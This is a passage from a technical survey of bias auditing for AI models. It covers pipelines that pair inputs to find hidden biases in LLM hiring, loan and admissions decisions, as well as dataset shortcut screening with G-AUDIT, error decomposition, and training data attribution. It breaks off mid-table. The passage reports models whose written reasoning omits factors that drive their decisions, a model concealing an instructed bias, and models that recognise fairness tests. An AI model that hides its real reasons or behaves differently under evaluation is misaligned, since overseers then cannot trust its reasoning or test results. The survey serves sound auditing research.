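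Checking the results after every stage gives chance several opportunities to produce a false alarm, so the pipeline sets a stricter threshold early on. Let *α*′ be the corrected threshold for one attribute, *z* the number of standard deviations that corresponds to it, and *t* the fraction of the inputs used so far. The pipeline stops and reports a bias if the *p*-value falls below

2 × [1 − Φ(*z*/√*t*)]

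where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the O'Brien–Fleming rule, which comes from clinical trials. With 84 attributes, *α*′ is about 0.0006 and *z* about 3.43. Halfway through the inputs, the *p*-value must be below roughly one in 800,000, and at the end it need only be below 0.0006. The pipeline also gives up on an attribute when simulations put its chance of ever reaching the threshold below 1%. Stopping early saved about a third of the cost. The whole study cost $5,043, or about $97 per reported bias, and most of the money paid for the target models' answers.

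### What the pipeline found

Arcuschin and colleagues audited seven models from 2025 on three tasks: choosing whom to interview for a software engineering job (1,336 résumés), approving loans (2,500 synthetic applications) and admitting students to a university (1,500 synthetic applications). The pipeline reported 52 biases, which shifted acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, averaging 3.4. The table shows how many models had each kind of bias and the range of the shifts.

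| The model favours | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 (2.8–5.1) | 5 (1.5–2.8) | 3 (2.6–6.0) |
| Ethnic minorities | 5 (2.7–5.1) | 2 (2.0–6.0) | 4 (2.6–5.8) |
| Minority religions | none | 1 (3.7) | none |
| Good English | none | 3 (2.1–4.8) | none |
| Formal writing | none | 2 (3.3–4.4) | none |
| Spanish speakers | 1 (4.0) | none | none |

Every reported bias about sex, ethnicity or religion favoured women or the minority group. The total of 52 counts some biases more than once, because the pipeline often tested one attribute in several forms. For sex, it changed pronouns in one test, changed first names in another, and added phrases such as "male Director" in a third. Counting each kind of bias once per model and task leaves 31.

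Only 35 of the 52 biases have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, even though all 52 passed a much stricter test. This is because Arcuschin and colleagues calculated the intervals with a formula for independent samples, which ignores the pairing and makes the intervals too wide.

They also describe the sizes of the shifts as lower bounds because their strict thresholds remove borderline cases, but that reasoning only supports a lower bound on the number of biases. Suppose a model's true shift is 3 points, a fifth of 1,600 pairs flip, and the corrected significance threshold is 0.001. The test would then detect the bias only about a quarter of the time, mostly when chance had made the shift look larger than it was. The smaller reported shifts may therefore be overestimates.

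Gao and colleagues found bias in a similar direction in most recent models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9, but models from 2024 onward either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, and women, by up to 5.8. Both groups of researchers suspect that the training developers use to make models safe and fair may have overcorrected. Neither group tested this. A direct test would compare the same model before and after that training.

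### Reasons the models left out

Arcuschin and colleagues show that the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which developers often monitor, can omit a factor that affects its decision. In one loan application, a 55-year-old janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income implausible for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the same figure a "strong income level" and approved the loan. The model did not give ethnicity as a reason in either case. Across 1,490 pairs, Claude favoured the minority version by 6.0 points and cited ethnicity in 1.7% of the cases where the decision changed.

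The pipeline leaves out any bias that a model states openly, however large. In a follow-up test on the hiring task, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, several times more than any bias in the table. The model cited it in 79% of its reasoning, so the pipeline did not report it. Living near the job raised acceptance by 20 points and was left out for the same reason. A company that wants to know everything that sways its model would need the discarded results too.

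The filter can also make a model look unbiased if its reasoning often mentions the attribute being tested. The pipeline reported no biases for Grok 4.1 Fast in admissions, where Grok often speculated in its reasoning about applicants' backgrounds. It discussed race in 67.5% of its reasoning on the original applications, compared with 6.0% for GPT-4.1. Arcuschin and colleagues write that the same bias operates in both models, but the pipeline did not measure whether race changed Grok's decisions because the filter had already removed that attribute. Under their definition, even a statement that an attribute is irrelevant counts as citing it. A model could therefore describe ethnicity as irrelevant, base its decisions on it and still pass the audit.

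Training a model to reason at length did not make its explanations more complete. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a conventional one, share a base model. On the loan task, each cited about 97% of the attributes that significantly changed its decisions and left out three.

Models can also hide an influence on request. The researchers told GPT-3.5-turbo to answer political questions as a Republican without revealing it. The model's rate of agreement with the statements was 23.4 percentage points higher than without the instruction, and its reasoning never mentioned the assigned identity. When the researchers assigned various party identities without asking for secrecy, the model mentioned them in 18% to 89% of cases.

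### Planted biases and repeated runs

To check the pipeline, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in Gemma 3 27B through its instructions. For each of 20 attributes from the loan task, they told the model to favour one side or the other, either secretly or openly, which made 80 cases. The pipeline should report the secret biases and filter out the open ones.

The method found 34 of the 40 secret biases (85%), with the correct direction each time, and filtered out all 40 open ones. In the six cases it missed, the decisions had shifted significantly, but the model that checks the reasoning wrongly counted related financial terms as a mention of the attribute. That checker agreed with human annotators on 84% of 100 samples, and when they disagreed, it more often reported a mention where the annotators found none.

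The real task is harder than this test. The planted instructions were to "always" approve one group and reject the other, whereas the biases in the main study changed only a few decisions in a hundred. The attributes also came from the pipeline's own list, so the test could not show whether the pipeline would have generated them. The 40 open cases tested only the filter. To estimate a false-positive rate for the whole pipeline, the researchers would have needed attributes they knew had no effect.

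Repeated runs gave fairly consistent results. Across five runs of the loan task on Gemma 3 12B, no two runs reported opposite biases. The pipeline reported a bias about sex every time, biases about English and formal tone four times, and a bias about ethnicity twice. An attribute's absence from one run's list is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't affect the model's output.

In another check, which supported the same conclusion, the researchers rewrote the résumés three times for each of nine attributes and tested all the versions on Gemma 3 12B. For each attribute, all three sets of rewrites shifted decisions in the same direction, but the size of the shift sometimes varied. One bias towards women was 2.0 points with two sets and 0.2 with the third. The four attributes that the pipeline had flagged in earlier runs shifted decisions by 1.6 points on average, compared with 2.0 for the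 five it had not flagged, such as willingness to relocate.

### Bad pairs and missing attributes

A paired test is reliable only if the rewrite changes nothing else that matters. In step 4, the pipeline discarded 235 of 556 candidate attributes (42%) because their rewrites failed this requirement. Résumés were the hardest to rewrite, with 65% of attributes discarded, compared with 20% for loans. The rewriting model made résumés longer by adding achievements, made schools more prestigious by replacing an associate degree from a community college with a bachelor's degree from Harvard, and made applicants older by adding decades of experience. Because the age attribute was discarded, the audit got no result on age from that test, even though age discrimination is a standard concern in hiring.

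Some confounded pairs still get through. Arcuschin and colleagues illustrate the bias towards formal writing with a man who wants a loan for a holiday. In the casual version, he wants to "just relax and have some great times". In the formal version, the holiday will let his family recharge and create memories, so the model may have responded to the mention of family rather than the tone. One of the researchers rated 75 pairs to check the rating model, and the two scores were within one point of each other 80% of the time. Agreement within one point is a loose standard on a five-point scale, because a single point can separate an acceptable pair from a confounded one.

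Even when the two inputs in a pair differ in only one detail, that detail can have several meanings. Speaking Spanish is a skill, but it also suggests a Hispanic background. To separate the two, the researchers compared Spanish with French, German and Mandarin on 200 résumés each. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points in four models. French and German had little effect, and Mandarin had a large effect in only one model. Background may therefore matter more than knowing a second language, but none of the results passed the corrected threshold. The four models also did not include QwQ-32B, where the pipeline had found the bias.

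The pipeline also cannot test an attribute unless o3 proposes it or a person adds it. The slice discovery algorithms described earlier start from a model's mistakes, but o3 has to guess from 30 inputs alone. It is instructed to look out for protected attributes, so its success in proposing sex and race is weak evidence that it would find something unexpected. Because the pipeline changes one attribute at a time, it can also miss a bias that appears only when two occur together.

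Not every reported bias is a fault. A lender might reasonably care whether an application is coherent, and an employer might value a second language that the job advertisement does not mention.

### Automated audits of judges and reasoning

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou et al., 2026) audits language models that judge which of two answers is better. It starts with seven known biases, such as a preference for longer answers. A "teacher" model rewrites the worse answer to exploit one of these biases, and the audited model chooses between the two answers and explains its choice. The teacher reads the explanations of wrong choices and proposes new biases, which go through the same process. Up to four rounds of this produced 14 to 48 biases for each of seven models. Rewriting wrong answers to exploit these biases raised the models' error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

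Unlike o3 in the other pipeline, the teacher learns from the target's actual mistakes. But BiasScope accepts a bias if the error rate rises at all, without testing for significance. A rewrite with no systematic effect would raise the measured rate about half the time, so some of the 14 to 48 accepted biases are probably noise.

*BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of bias in the reasoning itself. The researchers used multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Some of the questions give too little information to support any answer except "unknown". A judge model labelled each reasoning text for behaviours such as making assumptions about a group or "overthinking" (repeatedly doubting an answer and returning to the same options). The researchers then examined which behaviours predicted wrong answers that matched a stereotype.

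Overthinking was the strongest predictor of biased answers. Assumptions about groups did not predict them overall, but did when the question lacked information. When the researchers told a judge model to look for the behaviours associated with bias, its verdicts correlated with biased answers at 0.08 to 0.41, compared with 0.01 to 0.19 for existing methods. These verdicts could help a company choose which answers to review. The correlations don't show that overthinking causes bias, since a confusing question could produce both. BiasTrace also depends on what the model writes, so it would have difficulty detecting bias in the janitor's loan example, where each text reads like ordinary caution or optimism.

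### How the question changes the answer

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found a bias in favour of men. They wrote 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate a salary. Each model answered both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

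The male and female versions differed in their descriptions as well as in name and pronouns. The researchers wanted to imitate how people often describe men and women, so a man might be a "technical lead" and a woman a "people manager". When they gave both versions the same descriptions on 300 résumés, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models for the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four for the senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. These results do not contradict those of Arcuschin and colleagues, who used different models and pairs. A model could also favour women for interviews and still suggest lower salaries for them.

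The answer format can create an apparent bias. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) asked nine models to choose between résumés that differed only in a section on interests and community activities. When the models had to pick one, they mostly chose whichever came first, and the results implied an impact ratio of 39% for minority applicants, less than half of the four-fifths threshold. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time, and the apparent bias disappeared.

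Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The applications differed only in the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White applicants was 0.2 points, and the data ruled out a gap much larger than half a point. That is well below the 2.7 to 5.1 points that Arcuschin and colleagues found in hiring. But Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic profiles for each task and switched off the models' reasoning where possible, so newer models could still have biases that depend on other details or arise while they reason.

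When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. Equal ranks in such a test are weak evidence of how a model treats applicants in ordinary use. In the pipeline of Arcuschin and colleagues, the test is less obvious because the target model sees only one version of the input at a time.

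## Measuring imbalance and shortcuts in the training data

An auditor with the training data can search it for the cause of a bias, or for likely problems before anyone trains a model. The simplest measurement is a count, such as how many images came from each clinic and how many of those show cancer. Researchers have also developed ways to measure two things that counts alone don't show, which are whether a model could recognise the clinic from an image and whether more examples from a group would reduce the error rate for that group.

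### Utility and detectability

ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a collection of skin images from two clinics. One mainly treated patients at high risk of skin cancer, and the other was a general dermatology practice. The clinics used different cameras, and one regularly placed a ruler beside the lesion. A model trained on these images could learn to treat the camera or the ruler as a sign of cancer.

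G-AUDIT, developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), screens datasets for shortcuts like these. The study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. An earlier version, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025), describes two measurements for each recorded attribute. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability is how well a model can read the attribute from the input. A shortcut needs both, so a model cannot use the camera as a shortcut if it is unrelated to cancer or leaves no trace in the image.

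For an attribute *A* and a label *Y*, utility is their mutual information:

MI(*A*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *A*)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose that half of 1,000 images show malignant lesions, and that rulers appear in 400 of the malignant images and 100 of the benign ones. Without further information, the diagnosis is as uncertain as a coin toss, which is 1 bit. An image with a ruler is 80% likely to be malignant, and one without a ruler is 80% likely to be benign. Knowing whether there is a ruler therefore leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the ruler's utility is 0.28 bits. The utility would be 0 if rulers were equally common in both kinds of image, and 1 if they appeared in every malignant image and no benign one. Drenkow and colleagues rescale the results so that attributes with different numbers of categories are comparable.

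G-AUDIT measures detectability by training a separate model to predict the attribute from the input. It trains this model on part of the dataset, predicts the attribute for the rest, and repeats until it has a prediction *Â* for every example. Detectability is the mutual information between the attribute and the prediction, MI(*A*; *Â*).

This measure can be misleading when the attribute is correlated with the label. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*, the forerunner of G-AUDIT, demonstrated the problem with an attribute that did not exist. They marked some skin images as having an "artifact", choosing malignant ones more often, but did not change the images. Networks still predicted the marks well above chance, because they could recognise malignant lesions and guess from those. The solution is to measure only what the prediction reveals beyond the diagnosis:

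MI(*A*; *Â* | *Y*) = H(*Â* | *Y*) − H(*Â* | *A*, *Y*)

For the invisible artifact, this was indistinguishable from zero. G-AUDIT also trains separate predictors on the malignant and benign images, so that the predictors cannot use the diagnosis.

This correction is appropriate when the label causes the input's appearance, as when a disease changes a scan. When the input helps cause the label, the correction can create a false association. For example, if injuries and disease can both kill, patients who died without an injury are more likely to have had the disease. Injury and disease will then look related among the dead, even if they are independent in the population. G-AUDIT skips the correction in such cases, so someone has to know or assume whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label.

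### What G-AUDIT found

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin-lesion images, leaving out images with missing records. The label was malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
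| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size pose the greatest risk of shortcuts. The researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions, but a network could still predict the original height. They suggest that size and year are proxies for the camera or the clinic, which leave other traces in the image.

Even associations this weak can harm a model's performance. With equal numbers of malignant and benign images, a yes-or-no attribute that matched the diagnosis 63% of the time would have a utility of about 0.05. To estimate the harm, Drenkow and colleagues added a clearly visible artificial mark to the images and varied how often it matched the diagnosis. They trained models on these images, then tested them on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong diagnosis. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model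 gives a random malignant image a higher score than a random benign one. When the mark's utility matched that of year or image size, AUC fell by about 0.2. This is roughly an upper limit on the harm from real attributes, because they are harder to detect than the mark and their association with the diagnosis is unlikely to reverse completely at a new clinic.

The zero for skin colour means that skin colour is almost unrelated to the diagnosis in this dataset, so a model would gain little by using it as a shortcut. A dataset with only ten dark-skinned patients could also score zero, even though a model trained on it might do badly on dark skin. G-AUDIT is designed to find misleading correlations, one of the three causes of weak slices described earlier, but it can miss another, rare groups.

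Drenkow and colleagues also audited 5,201 passages from medical records, labelled for language that might stigmatise patients, such as "the patient claims to brush their teeth". The three tasks covered patients' credibility, their compliance with treatment, and their appearance or demeanour. In the last two, clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's sex or race. That does not rule out harm to a particular sex or race, because specialties treat different patients. The obstetrics and gynaecology patients were all female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

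A third audit covered 34,386 intensive-care records used to predict death. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values. A missing temperature, for example, appeared as a negative number, which any model could detect. Ventilator use was also highly detectable, but it may be a legitimate sign of how ill a patient is. G-AUDIT cannot distinguish a useful medical sign from a shortcut, so someone with medical knowledge has to review the ranking.

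### Whether a model uses the attribute

G-AUDIT ranks attributes, such as the camera or the year, that a model could learn to use as shortcuts. It does not examine the target model, so it cannot show whether that model relies on any of them.

Pavlak and colleagues tested such suspicions by adding artifacts to images from HAM10000, another skin-lesion collection. The method correctly classified the artifact as visible in 32 of 36 combinations of artifact and strength of association with the diagnosis. The four it missed all involved very light image compression, which had almost no effect on the trained models. Models generally lost more AUC when the artifact had higher utility. Among artifacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to harm performance more, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. High scores are therefore a good reason to test a model, at least for artifacts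 like these.

A network can retain information that has no effect on its decisions, so finding an attribute inside a model does not show that the model relies on it. Drenkow and colleagues took a trained skin-lesion classifier, froze all but its last layer, and retrained that layer to predict other attributes. The retrained classifier predicted sex with an F1 score of 0.77, where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.5. Yet sex carried almost no information about the diagnosis, so the original classifier had little to gain from using it.

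An auditor has to test a model's behaviour to establish that it uses a shortcut. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* mentions a model that had learned to associate clinicians' skin markings with malignant lesions and produced 40% more false positives on images with markings. An auditor could use G-AUDIT to choose attributes and then test each one with paired inputs.

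G-AUDIT can rank only attributes that someone has recorded. The ISIC audit did not include rulers, but the HAM10000 records did. For HAM10000, Pavlak and colleagues ranked image source as the greatest concern, followed by skin colour, rulers and ink markings.

### Splitting a gap into bias, variance and noise

A group can have a high error rate even if the model uses no shortcut. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a group's expected error into three parts. To see what they mean, imagine training the same type of model many times, each time on a new random sample of the same size:

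- Noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible predictions from the recorded features. Two people with identical records can have different incomes.
- Bias, in the statistical sense, is the error that arises when the model's typical prediction differs from the best possible one. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship has this problem however much data it gets.
- Variance is the error that arises because predictions change from one training sample to the next.

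For groups 0 and 1, the expected gap in error rates is

|(*N*₀ − *N*₁) + (*B*₀ − *B*₁) + (*V*₀ − *V*₁)|

where *N*, *B* and *V* are the noise, bias and variance terms. For yes-or-no predictions, the variance term subtracts cases in which the typical prediction is wrong, because a model that departs from it will be right.

With invented figures, the split might look like this:

| | Noise | Statistical bias | Variance | Error rate |
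|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6% | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| Group B | 8% | 3% | 8% | 19% |
| Difference in points | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

More examples from group B would reduce the variance, which accounts for six of the nine points. A more flexible model could reduce the statistical bias. Neither would reduce the noise; that would require measuring something else about the people. Chen and colleagues proved that if the noise differs between groups, a model can have equal expected error rates only if it is given more information or has more bias or variance than the best possible model. Without more information, equalizing the error rates often means making predictions worse for the group that is easier to predict.

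The split is difficult to calculate on real data because noise and statistical bias are hard to separate, although an auditor can estimate variance by retraining the model on different samples. Chen and colleagues estimated the noise in a census dataset of 32,561 people, where the task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. One method gave 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women, while another gave upper limits of 4.0% for men and 2.7% for women. Both results suggest that men's incomes were harder to predict.

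That dataset also shows how to look for missing information. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of the women who earned more than $50,000 but only 15.7% of the men. The gap was much smaller in other occupations, where it missed 54.3% of these women and 46.1% of the men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded features may explain managers' salaries better for men than for women. If so, dividing "manager" into more specific jobs could help, though they did not test this.

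### How error falls with more examples

A learning curve shows how a model's error changes as its training set grows. Chen and colleagues use one for each group:

error = *αn*^(−*β*) + *δ*

Here *n* is the number of training examples from the group, *α* and *β* determine how error falls as *n* grows, and *δ* is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The first term mostly reflects variance, while *δ* combines noise with any statistical bias that more data cannot remove.

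Take an invented group whose curve is error = 0.04 + 2/√*n*:

| Examples from the group | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 500 | 12.9% |
| 2,000 | 8.5% |
| 8,000 | 6.2% |

Each fourfold increase in the number of examples halves the part of the error above 4%. The first 1,500 extra examples reduce the error rate by 4.5 points, but the next 6,000 reduce it by only 2.2. Getting down to 5% would take 40,000 examples, and no number would bring it below 4%. Another group with the same curve but a floor of 9% would have an error rate five points higher, even with the same number of examples.

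In the census data, the gap between men's and women's false-negative rates fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. Chen and colleagues extrapolated that unlimited data would leave a gap of about 4 points in false-negative rates and 8 points in false-positive rates. The false-positive gap was already about 8 points (11.1% for men and 3.3% for women), so more data of the same kind would reduce the false-negative gap but barely change the false-positive gap.

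A group's size also does not always predict a model's error rate for that group. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients. White patients made up 70.8% of the dataset, but the model had the lowest error for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4%.

### Choosing the mix of groups

Chen and colleagues' curve counts only examples from the group itself, although a model can learn from other groups too. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, added a term for the whole training set:

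error for group *g* ≈ *σ*²*n*_*g*^(−*p*) + *τ*²*n*^(−*q*) + *δ*

Here *n*_*g* is the number of examples from the group and *n* is the total. If *τ* is zero, examples from other groups do not help. If *σ* is zero, it makes no difference which group the examples come from. The values of *σ*, *τ* and *δ* can all vary by group.

Rolf and colleagues used this formula to find the mix that minimises average error over the whole population. If *γ*_*g* is a group's share of the population, its share of the training data should be proportional to (*γ*_*g* *σ*_*g*²)^(1/(*p*+1)). Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population, both groups have the same *σ*, and *p* is 1/2, as in the invented curve. The minority should then make up about 19% of the training data. Even a developer that cares only about average accuracy should over-represent the minority, because an extra example reduces error more in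 a group with few examples.

The formula assumes that *p* is the same for every group, which was not always true in the five real datasets that Rolf and colleagues studied. For skin-lesion images, the fitted curves suggested that examples from patients under 55 did little to improve predictions for older patients, while examples from older patients improved predictions for the younger group. In the three datasets without images, the total number of examples seemed to matter more than the number from each group.

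These fits can be unreliable. Rolf and colleagues fitted curves to pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews, split evenly between history and fantasy, and used them to choose the mix for a larger training set. On average, these mixes gave a lower error for the worse-served genre than equal numbers of each genre or the population's proportions. But across ten pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre in a set of 40,000 reviews ranged from 0.002% to 82%, so relying on a single pilot of that size could lead to a very poor mix.

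More recent experiments suggest that some groups don't need their own examples in every stage of training. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained models on a random part of a dataset, then trained them further on 11 mixes of two groups. One group's share rose from 0% to 100% across the mixes, while the total number of examples stayed fixed. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether the further training included only older patients or none. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the further training left that source out. The models had already seen a random sample of the data, so the experiment doesn't show that they could do without a group entirely.

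Alloula and colleagues checked three common explanations for which groups benefit: that the group was rare in the original training data, that the model did badly on it at first, and that its labels were unbalanced. None consistently predicted the results. For example, X-rays of patients with support devices made up less than 20% of the original data, but adding more of them did not improve the model's performance on that group.

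They propose that the effect of changing the mix of groups in the training data depends on how far apart the two groups lie in the model's internal representation after the first stage of training. If the model represents old and young patients with the same diagnosis in nearly the same way, it can apply what it learns from one group to the other. They proved a version of this for models in which only the last layer is retrained: if the groups' representations nearly coincide for each label, changing the mix can do little to help one group in particular. In the experiments, greater separation also went with greater sensitivity to the mix, but the evidence that separation is the cause is preliminary. An auditor that finds an under-represented group could measure this separation before recommending more data collection, which takes less work than retraining on balanced data to see whether it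 helps.

### When the label measures the wrong thing

Counts, learning curves and G-AUDIT don't test whether the label is sound. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a case in which the label was the problem. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, such tools are used to assess about 200 million people in the US each year.

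Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital, along with their diagnoses, test results and costs. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Patients with the same score could therefore have quite different needs. Correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

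This happened because the algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, which its developers used as a stand-in for need. Because of unequal access to care, the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. In this sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses on average, but their care cost only 12% more.

Collecting more records from Black patients would not have solved this. It could have helped the algorithm predict their costs more accurately, but those costs understate their needs. Splitting the error into bias, variance and noise would not have revealed the problem either, because that method measures error against the recorded label. Chen and colleagues explicitly leave historical bias in labels outside their analysis. G-AUDIT might show an association between race and cost, but it could not show that cost was a poor measure of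 need.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* calls this fault "label bias". Obermeyer and colleagues could detect it because the patients' health records gave them a second measure of what the label was supposed to represent. Their remedy was to change what the algorithm predicts. According to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*, moving away from predictions based only on cost reduced the bias by 84%.

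## Tracing an error to particular training examples

Training data attribution starts from the model's behaviour rather than the dataset, and estimates how that behaviour would change if the developer left out certain training examples. If a model misses collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain, an auditor would want to know which training images make those misses more likely.

The direct way to find out is to leave out an example, retrain the model and compare. Let *θ* be the model's weights after training on all *n* examples, and *θ*₋ᵢ its weights after training on all but example *i*. Removing the example changes the model's output *f* for a test input *z* by

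*f*(*z*; *θ*₋ᵢ) − *f*(*z*; *θ*)

Measuring the effect of removing each of 50,000 images would mean retraining 50,000 times. The results would also be noisy, because training a network twice on the same data with different random seeds can produce noticeably different models. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) point out in *TRAK* that the training data cannot explain these differences, so an attribution method has to average over several training runs. Most methods estimate the effect without retraining for every example.

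### Influence functions

An influence function makes this estimate from the slope and curvature of the loss. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss *L*, and at the minimum the gradient of *L* is zero. If example *i*, with loss *ℓ*ᵢ, now counts for slightly more, by an amount *ε*, the new minimum satisfies

∇*L*(*θ*) + *ε*∇*ℓ*ᵢ(*θ*) = 0

For a small change Δ in the weights, ∇*L* moves from zero to about *H*Δ, where *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of *L*. The weights therefore change by about −*εH*⁻¹∇*ℓ*ᵢ. Removing the example corresponds to *ε* = −1/*n*, so the output changes by about

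(1/*n*) × ∇*f*(*z*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*ℓ*ᵢ

Here ∇*ℓ*ᵢ is how the example's loss changes with the weights, *H*⁻¹ accounts for how much changing the weights would raise the loss on the rest of the data, and ∇*f*(*z*) is how the output changes with the weights.

Suppose a model has one weight and predicts the same number for everyone. Trained to minimise squared error on 100 values with a mean of 50, it predicts 50. If one of the values is 149, the formula estimates that removing it would lower the prediction by 0.99, and the true drop is 1. If ten of the values are 149, adding up the estimates for all ten gives a drop of 9.9, but removing them together lowers the prediction by 11, because each remaining value counts for more once the others are gone. The error therefore grows from 1% for one value to 10% for ten.

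Influence functions make larger errors on neural networks, because their derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. Neither is generally true of a network. Park and colleagues found that, on standard image and language tasks, influence functions were much worse than their own method at predicting the effects of retraining. The Hessian is also enormous, with a trillion entries for a model with a million weights.

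### TRAK

TRAK, the method that Park and colleagues built, replaces the network with a logistic regression, for which there is a good formula for leaving out one example. It works as follows:

1. Take the log-odds of the right answer as the output, *f* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Near the trained weights, treat *f* as a linear function of the weights. The network then behaves like a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients of *f*.
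2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix to shrink it from millions of numbers to a much shorter list, *φ*. This roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are.
3. Score training example *i* for test example *z* with the formula

   *τ*(*z*)ᵢ = *φ*(*z*)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ *φ*ᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢ)

   where Φ stacks the shortened gradients of all the training examples.
4. Repeat this with several models, each trained on a random part of the data, and average the results.
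5. Shrink all the scores towards zero and set the smallest to zero, since most outputs depend on only a few training examples.

A positive score means the example helps the model get *z* right, so removing it should make the model's prediction on *z* worse. The last factor in the formula reduces the scores of examples the model has already learned. The factor is 0.01 if the model is 99% confident of the right answer for a training example, and 0.5 if it is 50% confident.

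To test the scores, Park and colleagues trained models on 100 random halves of a dataset. For each test example, they added up the scores of the training examples in each half and measured the rank correlation between these totals and the models' outputs. An earlier method, datamodels, does well on this test but can require training tens of thousands of models. On image classifiers and the language model BERT, TRAK did about as well with less than a hundredth of the computation.

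Checking scores against retrained models is much more informative than looking at the top-scoring examples. Park and colleagues warn that visual similarity between two images doesn't fully capture how much one affects the model's output on the other. A training X-ray can look just like the one the model misread but have contributed little to the mistake.

### From one output to a whole slice

A bias audit examines a slice rather than a single output. The scores are additive, so an auditor can average them over the test examples in a slice to estimate how each training example affects the slice's average log-odds. Log-odds are used instead of the error rate because the error rate changes only when a prediction crosses the threshold, so it has no useful gradient. This can mislead, because a training example can raise the average log-odds by making the model more confident on cases it already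 gets right.

*Generalized Group Data Attribution* (Ley, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single output with any measurable property of the model, such as its accuracy on a test set. This matters for audits because some fairness measures, such as the ratio of two groups' selection rates, are not sums of contributions from individual people.

Ley and colleagues also attribute the property to groups of training examples. Leaving out one group at a time from a dataset with 100 groups takes 101 training runs, however many examples there are. Adapting faster methods such as TRAK to groups made the computation up to 10 to 50 times faster, with some loss of accuracy. Groups can also make the results easier to use, because an auditor can investigate "images from the second clinic" more easily than a list of 10,000 file names.

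### Gopher: subsets that a person can describe

Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, built Gopher, which looks for describable groups in tables of data. If *F* is a measure of bias, such as the difference between two groups' selection rates, the "causal responsibility" of a subset *S* of the training data is

*R*(*S*) = [*F*(*θ*) − *F*(*θ*₋ₛ)] / *F*(*θ*)

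where *θ*₋ₛ is the model trained without the subset. A value of 1 means that removing the subset eliminates the bias, and a negative value means that removing it makes the bias worse. Gopher searches for subsets in three steps:

1. It lists single conditions, such as "aged 45 or over", and drops any that cover less than a set share of the data, 5% in the main experiments.
2. It joins conditions into longer descriptions. It keeps a longer description only if it still covers enough data and has a higher estimated responsibility than each of the two it came from.
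3. It ranks the descriptions by responsibility divided by the share of data covered, and skips those that overlap too much with one already chosen.

The estimates come from a second-order influence function, which allows for interactions between the removed examples. In the example with ten values of 149, it gives the exact answer, a drop of 11. Pradhan and colleagues then retrained the models without the chosen subsets to measure the real effect. The table shows the top subset for each of three datasets:

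| Dataset | Bias | Subset removed | Share of training data | Reduction in bias |
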